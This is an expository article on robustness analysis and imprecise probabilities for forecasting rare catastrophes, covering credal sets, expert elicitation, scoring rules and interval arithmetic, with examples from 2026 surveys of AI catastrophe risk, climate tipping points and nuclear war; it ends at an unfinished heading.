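# Robustness analysis and imprecise probabilities in forecasting rare catastrophic risks

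## Why one number is not enough for a rare catastrophe

Robustness analysis and imprecise probabilities are methods for forecasting when nobody can state the inputs exactly. An imprecise probability is a range or a set of distributions, used because the evidence does not single out one value. Robustness analysis checks whether a conclusion holds across all reasonable inputs, models and methods. These methods matter most for rare catastrophic risks, which are possible events with very large harm and few or no past instances from which to estimate a frequency. Examples include a nuclear war between great powers, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, and the loss of human control over advanced AI.

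### Why counting fails

An insurer can estimate an ordinary risk by counting past cases. If 2,000 of a million drivers had a serious crash last year, the frequency was 0.2%, and next year's will probably be similar.

Between 1945 and 2026, there was no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. That gives a frequency of zero in 81 years, but hardly anyone would accept zero as the probability. It is better to use the record to work out which yearly probabilities would make 81 years without such a war surprising. At 3.6% a year, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty. At 1% a year it would happen 44% of the time, and at 0.01% a year, 99% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the record therefore excludes only values above roughly 3.6% a year. Over a century, 3.6% a year compounds to about 97% and 0.01% a year to about 1%, and we can't tell from the count which is closer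 to the truth.

Even this overstates how much we know, because the calculation treats every year as a repeat of the same experiment, although arsenals and alliances changed between 1962 and 2026. For AI systems more capable than any yet built, there are no years to count. For human extinction, there could never be usable years to count, because anyone counting them lives in a world where it has not happened.

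### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. It holds thirty red marbles and sixty others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and all the uncertainty about that draw is chance, so studying the urn for longer would not help. A bet on blue involves chance too, but also ignorance of how many blue marbles there are. Counting the marbles would remove the ignorance and leave the chance unchanged. Statisticians call chance in the world aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. In forecasts of catastrophe, most of the uncertainty usually comes from ignorance. For example, whether a particular safeguard would hold against a particular AI system depends largely on facts about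 the two that are already settled, even if nobody has yet run the test.

Many people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. They would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable. People disagree about what this shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments find the pattern less often than its fame suggests, and that one rival explanation is that people suspect a trick from anybody who offers them a bet on unknown odds. The urn is still useful for defining terms, whoever is right.

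### Ranges, credal sets and averages

A point estimate is a single number given as the probability of an event or the value of an input, such as 1/3 for the probability of red. A range runs from a lower probability to an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest values that the evidence allows. For blue, the lower probability is 0 and the upper is 2/3.

A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence allows. For the urn it contains every distribution that puts 1/3 on red and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining a committee, each member of which holds one exact distribution. The committee's views contain more than the ranges do. Blue runs from 0 to 2/3 and so does yellow, and a reader with only those two ranges might suppose that both could be near zero together. No member of the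 committee believes that, because for every one of them blue and yellow add up to 2/3. (For an uncertain quantity such as a death toll, the counterpart of a range is a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose the true distribution.)

Putting probabilities on the possible probabilities gives a single number again, but that number no longer reflects the forecaster's ignorance. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the blue marbles and so gives equal weight to each of the 61 possible counts, from 0 to 60. The average count is 30, so the probability of blue is 30/90, or 1/3. This is the same as the probability of red, so the forecaster has to treat the two colours alike in a single bet. A forecaster who gave equal weight only to the counts from 0 to 30 would get 1/6, and nothing known about the urn favours either weighting. The range of 0 to 2/3 doesn't depend on a choice of weighting.

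Averaging is more misleading for catastrophes because the highest estimate can determine almost the entire result. Someone who thinks the probability is either 0.01% or 10%, and gives each an even chance, gets an average of just over 5%, nearly all of which comes from the 10% figure and the even weight on it. A reader who sees only "5%" cannot distinguish it from a 5% based on decades of records.

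People still have to choose, and for one choice between fixed options the expected loss depends only on the average probability. A single number is therefore enough for that choice if the weights behind the average can be trusted. Keeping the full distribution over probabilities also shows how quickly to change one's mind as marbles are drawn. The disagreement is over where the weights come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the difficulty of explaining why a degree of belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Those who favour exact probabilities blame limited brainpower and self-knowledge for this difficulty, while those who favour imprecise ones think that even a perfect reasoner might have no exact answer if the evidence is thin enough. The second view seems to fit rare catastrophes better,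 since more thinking does not supply the missing cases.

### Sensitivity and robustness

If the inputs are given as ranges, the result is usually a range too. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs change, and robustness analysis checks whether the conclusion still holds.

Suppose a government would pay for a safeguard if the probability of disaster were above 0.1%. That figure is its decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the costs. An analyst moves one disputed input from the bottom of its range to the top, and the forecast rises from 1% to 20%. The forecast is very sensitive to that input, but the conclusion is robust because the government should pay at either end. If the forecast instead rose only from 0.09% to 0.11%, the decision would change because the forecast would cross the threshold.

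Philosophers of science also use "robust" for a finding that independent methods agree on. In the standard example, from the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen different ways of calculating Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance). The values roughly matched, which convinced many of the remaining doubters that atoms were real. Such agreement is persuasive because separate methods are unlikely to share a mistake, but it is much less persuasive if the methods share data or assumptions.

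### The AI estimates of 2026

In September 2026, forecasts of AI catastrophe became general news. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reported this alongside a remark by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* reported figures from several other researchers, with a warning that they may not represent the field.

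Other estimates come from more organised studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading language models each research the questions and submit probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run from MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers.

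| Forecast | Outcome | When asked | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | May–June 2026 | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| AIRO, median of four models (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 10 September 2026 | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
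| Expert panel, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | May–June 2026 | 62% by 2050 |
| Delphi study, mean for the highest of 24 risks (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | September–November 2025 | 21.5% by September 2030 |
| Evan Hubinger (Harford) | All humans killed | September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade |
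| Adam Gleave (Mint) | AI-driven catastrophe or extinction | 2026 | 15% over several decades |
| Nate Soares (Mint) | Human extinction | 2026 | Over 50% within a decade |
| Roman Yampolskiy (Mint) | Human extinction, unless humanity changes course | 2026 | 99.9% over a century |

Part of this spread comes from differences in the event being forecast rather than from disagreement. In the same weeks and for the same year, the same expert panel gave a 2% chance to an event that kills a tenth of humanity and a 62% chance to one that kills fifty people. Some definitions set an even lower threshold. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use those thresholds.

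The Delphi figure of 21.5% is about seventy times the panel's 0.3% for nearly the same deadline, but most of that gap disappears when the outcomes are more similar. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance that their smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion) would happen by 2031, apparently on condition that it happens at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it ever happens gives roughly 15%, though medians do not multiply exactly. The two groups still disagree somewhat, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, and the panel's figure should therefore be higher than the Delphi figure if they agreed.

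The estimates also depend on how each group summarises its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median, which a few very high answers hardly affect, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which such answers pull upward. Participants in the Saeri study also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who specialise in a danger may well rate it higher. The study's interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its 21.5% shows how far the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. Its ends are not lower and upper probabilities, since a large sample of people who are all guessing can produce a narrow interval.

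The Delphi study's best-known finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls a risk of that size "intolerable" under most established frameworks. But Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes in the severity scale's wording could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the count of 18 is not robust in the sense above. The 18 figures also can't be added up to give the probability that at least one catastrophe happens. The researchers did not ask for that probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated.

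The four models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) gave forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models have presumably learned from much of the same text, and they search the web, where the human estimates are available. They are therefore not fully independent of each other or of the human panels, and any agreement among them or with the panel is weaker evidence than Perrin's. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, but a benchmark can only grade questions whose answers are known, which rules out forecasts for 2100. AIRO also reruns its forecasts every week, so an AIRO figure means little without its date.

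People who repeat a forecast tend to drop or change its definitions and dates. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that "could kill millions", and left out that a financial loss of $100 billion would also count. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which urges readers to be more careful with such numbers, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changed it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

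Forecasters would still disagree a great deal even if all this were cleared up. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Their answers differed by a factor of more than 160, even though the outcome and deadline were the same. Forecasts also depend on assumptions about the future. For the panel's catastrophe by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The unconditional 0.3% blends such cases, so a reader who sees only that number cannot tell how much it depends on the speed of progress.

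There are two broad responses to such numbers. One is to break the forecast into parts, give each part a range that the evidence can support, and see whether the decision changes anywhere within those ranges. This kind of modelling is new for AI, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists its unsolved questions, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. The other response is to wait for better data before doing anything costly. Its supporters can cite critics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these forecasts should not guide governments, though they grant that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence. The value of waiting depends on whether the missing data can arrive in time to change the decision.

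## Breaking the forecast into parts and setting a range for each

### Defining the event and the deadline

Before splitting a forecast into parts, forecasters need to define exactly what would count as the event and the deadline for it to happen. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, published by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) call a question well defined if the people assessing it could, at least in principle, settle the answer in a way they would all accept. One test is whether they can describe a study that would settle it, even if nobody could carry it out. They also suggest checking each word of the question and replacing any that is ambiguous, such as "high", or that contains a judgement about acceptable risk, such as "safe" or "negligible". "Catastrophe"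 fails this test until someone defines it by a number of deaths or a sum of money. EFSA's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* comes much closer with the question of whether no founder population of a pest will enter the EU within a specified period.

The definition should also state what the forecaster assumes people will do in the meantime. A forecast will usually be higher if it leaves out the precautions that a warning might prompt. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates and generally read them as assuming business as usual. They suspect that this assumption overstates the risk, but add that economic development can also make the world more fragile.

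### Splitting the event into steps

In an invented example, an agency wants the probability that a new technology will cause a catastrophe within ten years, and it has already set the death toll that would count as one. Its analysts think a catastrophe would require a hazard to arise, containment to fail, and the failure to escalate.

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard arises within ten years | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
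| Containment fails, given the hazard | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| It escalates to catastrophe, given both | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.25 |

The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the three:

P(catastrophe) = P(hazard) × P(failure | hazard) × P(escalation | hazard and failure)

The vertical bar means "given". The best guesses multiply to 0.00225, or about 1 in 440. This rule is exact if there is no other route to the catastrophe. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already assumes the earlier steps have happened. People often use the wrong number here. The probability that containment fails has to be estimated for a world where the hazard has arisen. Other safeguards may well have already failed in that world, so an average over ordinary working days would be too low.

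Splitting a forecast into steps helps because there is often more evidence about the steps than about the catastrophe itself. Nobody has data on pandemics caused by laboratory research on enhanced influenza viruses, but there are records of laboratory infections and biosecurity failures. Beard and colleagues describe several estimates that researchers built from those two kinds of event. They also describe one by Martin Hellman, which multiplies estimates for four steps leading from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis to a nuclear war. Benford and colleagues say that a calculation is likely to combine the parts more reliably than an expert can by judgement alone. Because more steps mean more work, they recommend separating out the parts with the largest uncertainties and dealing with the smaller uncertainties together at the end.

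Using the same structure doesn't make estimates agree, though. Beard and colleagues report that two of the influenza estimates used the same simple model for the same risk but differed by a factor of more than ten million, because the researchers chose different inputs. A reader who saw only one estimate would have had no hint of this disagreement, which is the main reason to attach a range to every input.

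### Where a range comes from

Sometimes analysts have a little relevant data. Suppose the agency had run twenty realistic drills and containment had failed in three of them. The failure rate would be 15%, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 38%, close to the range in the table. But this interval accounts only for the small number of drills. Benford and colleagues point out that the choice of data and statistical model adds uncertainty, which somebody has to judge. If the staff knew each drill was coming, for example, the analysts should probably raise the top of the range.

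Forecasters can also combine expert judgment with data. Picard and Vander Wiel (2016), in *Imprecise Probability Methods for Weapons UQ*, use an example from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Staff there dropped a 2.5 kg anvil on detonators 25 times, from heights between 45 and 90 cm. They wanted to know whether the probability that a 5 cm drop would set one off was no more than one in a million, as required. Before the tests, the scientist in charge had guessed that half the detonators would go off at 70 cm, give or take a factor of 1.2, and a tenth at half that height, give or take a factor of 1.5 in the ratio of the two heights. Picard and Vander Wiel turned his guesses into a single exact distribution, combined it with the test results, and got a probability of 0.45216 that the detonators met the requirement.

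The paper prints five decimal places to show how misleading such precision is. Many other distributions fit the scientist's rough guesses, and each gives a different answer. The paper favors keeping all of them as a credal set and reporting the lower and upper probabilities. It acknowledges that no sharp line separates the distributions that fit from those that don't, so somebody has to judge where the range ends.

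When there are no data, the range can be set by asking which bets an analyst would accept. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) define the ends of a range this way in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if containment fails, with all money returned if the hazard never arises. An analyst with a range of 0.05 to 0.40 would buy the ticket for 5 cents or less, sell one for 40 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. Somebody with an exact probability of 0.15 would buy below 15 cents and sell above it, and somebody who knew nothing would refuse to bet at any price between 0 and $1. For human extinction, the bet can only be a thought experiment, because nobody would be left to collect. Analysts more often ask experts to compare the event with a known frequency, such as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5%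 of the balls are red.

EFSA interprets ranges differently. According to Benford and colleagues, a range shows where the probability would lie if the assessor took more time to specify it precisely, which implies that there is an exact answer to find. Picard and Vander Wiel think their scientist could not have reached exact values however long he thought. The arithmetic is the same on both views, but on EFSA's view harder thinking should be enough to narrow the range, while on the other view it takes new evidence.

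### EFSA's scale of approximate probabilities

In every scientific assessment, EFSA must report which uncertainties it found and how they affect the conclusion. For judgements that don't come from statistics, Benford and colleagues recommend a scale they adapted from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
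| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% |

Assessors may choose one band, combine several, use a range of their own, or give an exact probability if they can. Those who feel very unsure can start with the whole scale and remove the bands the evidence rules out. If they can't remove any, they report the answer as inconclusive. They should base their judgement on the numbers and print the range beside any of the scale's verbal terms they use.

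Forecasts need numbers because verbal estimates can be misread. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

The procedure can be quick. For *Microbiological safety of aged meat*, the five members of an EFSA working group each judged how certain they were that five statements were correct, using the standard bands or any range they preferred. They then met and agreed on an answer. Judging separately first makes it harder for one confident colleague to sway the rest, but the agreed range doesn't show how much the members initially disagreed.

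The scale is too coarse for rare catastrophes. Its lowest band runs from 0% to 1%, so it groups the invented example's 0.225% with one in a million and can't show whether a forecast is above or below a decision threshold of 0.1%. The scale is fine enough for the individual steps. For example, the hazard's range of 5% to 30% nearly matches "very unlikely" and "unlikely" combined. This is another reason to split the forecast, since people can use the scale to judge each step and then calculate the very small probabilities from those judgements.

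### Asking climate scientists for ranges

The study by Kriegler and colleagues is a good example of how to ask a large group of experts for ranges. It concerned tipping points, where a little more warming can push part of the climate system into a very different state. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists filled in an interactive computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities.

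The researchers reported on five events and defined the final state of each. Greenland would become largely ice-free, West Antarctica would break up into an archipelago, and at least half of the Amazon rainforest would turn into savannah, grassland or seasonal forest. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would largely shut down, and the Pacific would shift towards lasting El Niño conditions. Because ice sheets take centuries to melt, the question was whether warming before 2200 would trigger each change, that is, start it or make it inevitable. The scientists answered separately for three levels of warming above the temperature in 2000: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C.

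For each event they chose, the scientists first said whether it was more likely to be triggered or not. Next they crossed out the labels on a list of verbal probabilities that did not fit their beliefs. They then gave a lower and an upper probability, with instructions to be conservative. Starting with the whole scale and narrowing it is meant to counter anchoring, in which people pick a number early and stay too close to it. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the scientists could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

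A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and different scientists' ranges were often far apart. To combine them, the researchers took the scientists who rated themselves most expert on each event and averaged their lower and upper probabilities separately. They doubted that equal weights were justified, so they also let each expert's weight vary from zero to twice an equal share, and used the lowest resulting average as the lower end. In effect, this averages only the less worried half of the experts.

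They also asked how learning that one system had tipped would change the probability that another would tip. From all this they calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events.

| Warming above 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

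The upper bound was 1 in every case but one, so it says almost nothing. The lower bounds are informative all the same. They contradict the common description of tipping points as improbable events with large consequences, and they are well above the probabilities that economists were then using. One prominent model, for instance, gave a 1.2% chance of a catastrophic loss at 2.5 °C of warming. (Kriegler and colleagues note that this comparison is a loose one, because nobody knows how much a tipping point would cost.)

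The lower bounds may be too high. Participation was voluntary, which may have attracted scientists who were already worried, and asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Ranges help with this, since a scientist who was concerned but doubtful could combine a high upper probability with a lower one of zero. Many gave a lower probability of zero, in 71% of cases for the smallest warming and 10% for the largest. A harder problem is that some scientists declined to give probabilities partly because they thought an event was remote, and their absence from the average probably pushed the lower bounds up a little. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* reports more generally that many climate experts refuse to take part in such exercises, and that those who do disagree too much to settle on a single distribution.

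Later research has generally moved towards greater concern. Early estimates put the danger above 5 °C of warming since preindustrial times, according to *Tipping points ahead?*, while more recent climate reports put some thresholds at 1 to 2 °C. Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, ran a simplified computer model of four of the five systems, leaving out El Niño. If countries follow the policies of 2020 until 2100, the model gives a 45% risk of tipping by 2300, with a range of 23% to 71%, even if temperatures later fall back below 1.5 °C. Warming in that scenario peaks at about 3.3 °C above preindustrial levels, which is in the middle row of the table after adjusting for the different baselines. The 45% falls within the older bounds of 0.16 and 1, but so would any figure above 16%.

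The newer range also means something different, because its ends come from cooler and warmer responses of the climate to the same emissions. Each percentage includes uncertainty about the tipping thresholds, since Möller and colleagues ran the model many times with different thresholds and counted how often a system tipped. The result therefore depends on the distributions they drew the thresholds from, so the newer range isn't necessarily more complete. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* tested this dependence in its own calculation by replacing the distributions with flat ones, and the probabilities changed.

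### Methods for estimating the risk of extinction

Climate scientists at least have models and ancient ice to consult, and human extinction offers much less. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, argued that none of the existing estimates rested on a rigorous method suited to the question. They compared seven methods that researchers could use. Four were established:

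- simple elicitation, which means asking people for a number
- Bayesian updating on the whole body of evidence
- evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities
- Bayesian networks, which link many events through conditional probabilities, much as the invented example links three

The other three were new. One modelled how trends found by scanning news and research might influence each other. Another gave people extinction scenarios as reference points before asking them for a number. The last used heavy computation to work through large numbers of possible worlds.

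Tonn and Stiefel's nine criteria included the effort involved, how well a method can represent extinction, whether it can use scientific estimates of contributing events, and how easily outsiders can follow it. They also included accuracy, but only "in other contexts", since nobody can check a forecast of extinction. They recommended combining the methods and did not name a best one. Seven years later, Beard and colleagues endorsed most of their recommendations and also found no single best method, but wanted researchers to make more use of Delphi studies and other structured ways of questioning experts.

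Combining a network with direct estimates seems right because the two methods fail in different ways. A network makes its assumptions visible but may leave out a route to the disaster, while a person estimating the probability directly can allow for unlisted routes but can't easily explain how. The two estimates are worth comparing before anyone averages them, in case they are far apart.

### How ranges go wrong

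The most familiar fault is overconfidence, which makes ranges too narrow. The problem grows when a forecast combines several ranges. If each of the three ranges in the invented example had an 80% chance of containing the right value, and the errors were unrelated, all three would be right only about half the time. Discussion among experts may help. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* (Singh, Sinner and colleagues, 2017) found that experts judging threats to bays in New Zealand agreed more, but gave wider ranges, when they worked in groups. This fits the idea that people working alone overlook reasons for doubt, though it doesn't prove that the wider ranges were more accurate.

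A range can also be too wide to be useful. An expert who answers "0 to 1" can never be wrong, so one who fears embarrassment has a reason to widen the range. Analysts can check a range by asking what would have to be true at each end. The top of the range for containment failure is 40%, so they should be able to describe a believable world in which containment fails that often. The top is too high if they can't, and too low if they can easily describe a world in which containment fails 60% of the time.

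The format of the question also matters. When people give percentages, they favour round numbers. In the forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. This does little harm when forecasting an election, but for a rare catastrophe, the smallest whole percentage above zero, 1%, is more than four times the 0.225% in the invented example and ten thousand times one in a million. Asking for "one chance in how many?" makes it easier to give very small probabilities. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a similar remedy for rounding, converting the probabilities into odds first. An analyst can easily test for the problem by asking the same question in both formats and comparing the answers.

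### Do ranges throw information away?

Some forecasters object that a person who could say "14%" loses useful information by saying "10% to 33%" instead. The strongest evidence for this comes from Friedman and colleagues, who studied forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The data contained 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

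They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens (0.4 squared) and 0.36 if it doesn't (0.6 squared), so lower is better. They then sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the scores became. Sorting into two categories corresponds to using phrases such as "we judge", and sorting into three corresponds to using low, medium and high confidence.

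| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters: mean loss (median) | Superforecasters: mean loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, narrow at the ends | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The losses for superforecasters look very large partly because their scores were already so close to zero. But rounding consistently made their forecasts less accurate, and the average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven probability categories. Ordinary forecasters did better with an hour of training in probability, while education and skill with numbers made almost no difference.

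These results count against vague words and coarse categories, but much less against the kind of range in the invented example. Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecaster's number with the midpoint of a fixed category. An analyst who reports "0.15, range 0.05 to 0.40" keeps the number and adds a range. The study gives a good reason to report the best guess along with the range, and to choose the ends of the range freely.

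It is less clear whether the findings carry over to rare events. One of the study's co-authors told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. The data support this for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts from 0% to 14%, rounding made the superforecasters' scores 85.8% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss was only 3.4%, and the median score improved slightly. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the mean and the median. Many people's very low forecasts were apparently too low, so rounding them up to about 7% improved their scores.

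The tournament also didn't test whether anybody can tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand over a decade, which is the kind of difference that matters most for catastrophes. It shows that careful people can tell 10% from 15% on questions about the next few months. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, while the invented example runs for ten years. If all 380 questions had concerned events with a probability of 0.225%, fewer than one would have happened on average. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors at this scale. A forecast of 0.5% when the right figure is 0.01% is too high by a factor of fifty, which could easily reverse a decision, but the error adds only 0.000024 to the expected penalty.

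### Scoring a forecast that is a range

Scores also give forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. A score is called strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that minimizes the expected penalty.

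*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) proves that no score consisting of a single real number can ensure that forecasters do best by reporting their true lower and upper probabilities. For example, suppose a range's score is the average of the Brier scores at its two ends, where lower is better. The range of 0.05 to 0.40 scores 0.631 if containment fails and 0.081 if it holds. The midpoint, 0.225, does better in both cases, scoring 0.601 and 0.051, so the forecaster has a reason to hide the range.

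Giving ranges better scores doesn't solve this. If a range scored better than the exact forecasts, some people with exact beliefs would gain by pretending to be unsure. To avoid creating that incentive, a range can at best tie with some exact forecast, and a tie gives nobody a reason to report the range.

Philosophers disagree about what the theorem implies. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend it slightly and use it against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who holds that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and also that they should often be imprecise. They argue that these two views are incompatible. The theorem concerns what a score can reward and doesn't supply the missing evidence that would justify an exact number, though somebody who prefers exact probabilities could take it as a reason to give up ranges. A forecaster who reports 0.225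 because of the scoring rule knows no more about containment than before.

More recent replies consider the person who will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask what it means to say that the chance of rain is between 20% and 30%, and develop ways of scoring and checking such statements. On this approach, forecasters may need to give a range when they don't know which decision the forecast will inform, and so don't know which mistakes will be serious. People who publish forecasts of catastrophes are usually in this position.

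*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes a way around the theorem. The decision-maker tells the forecaster which methods might be used to turn a range into a choice, such as averaging or preparing for the worst case. The scoring rule then uses one of these methods, chosen at random. A forecaster who tailored the report to averaging could score badly if the worst-case method were chosen. If the rule is designed well, the forecaster does best by reporting an honest range.

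This difficulty doesn't arise when the range is for a quantity that people will eventually observe, such as a number of deaths. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* describes a score that rewards honest intervals by penalizing width and adding a further penalty if the true value falls outside the interval. But nobody observes the true probability that containment would fail. Even a perfect scoring rule would be of little use for a single catastrophe ten years away, because the result would come too late and would be only one case. The agency could instead score its forecasters on things that happen every year, such as the number of near misses or failed drills, and give more weight to the ranges of those who score well.

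## Carrying the ranges through to the result

### Multiplying the ends of the ranges

In the invented example, the best guesses for the three steps multiply to 0.00225. The simplest way to carry the ranges through is interval arithmetic, which finds the lowest and highest results that the input ranges allow. A product of positive numbers is smallest when every input is at the bottom of its range and largest when every input is at the top:

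Lowest: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00005

Highest: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03

If all three ranges are right, the probability of the catastrophe is between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 33. The top is 600 times the bottom, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 12.5, because the factors multiply (6 for the hazard, 8 for containment and 12.5 for escalation). This is a drawback of splitting a forecast into many parts, since each extra uncertain step widens the range of the result.

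Interval arithmetic does not specify which values between the ends are more likely or how the inputs depend on each other. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, distinguish leaving the dependence unspecified from assuming that the inputs are independent. Independence is a definite claim about probabilities, whereas ordinary interval arithmetic allows any value of one input to occur with any value of another.

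When an input appears twice in a formula, treating each appearance as a separate range can give impossible results. If containment fails with a probability of 0.05 to 0.40, it holds with a probability of 0.60 to 0.95. Adding those two ranges gives 0.65 to 1.35, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. The upper end combines a 40% chance of failing with a 95% chance of holding, which can't both be true. The analyst should choose one value for the input, use it everywhere in the formula, and then repeat the calculation with the next value.

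A similar mistake is easy to make when working backwards from a target. Suppose the agency wants to know how reliable containment must be to keep the probability of catastrophe below 0.1%. It can't find out by rearranging the formula and dividing the range for catastrophe by the range for the product of the other two probabilities. That division treats the chance of catastrophe as if it could vary separately from the other two inputs, when it actually depends on them. With the example's own ranges, dividing 0.00005–0.03 by 0.001–0.075 gives a chance of containment failure between 0.0007 and 30, but no probability can exceed 1. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) describes the same error in calculations of how thoroughly to clean up a polluted site.

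The correct method is to set the other inputs to their worst values. Containment may then fail at most 0.001 ÷ (0.30 × 0.25) of the time, or 1.3%. An agency that used only its best guesses would accept a failure rate of 6.7%.

### What Monte Carlo sampling adds

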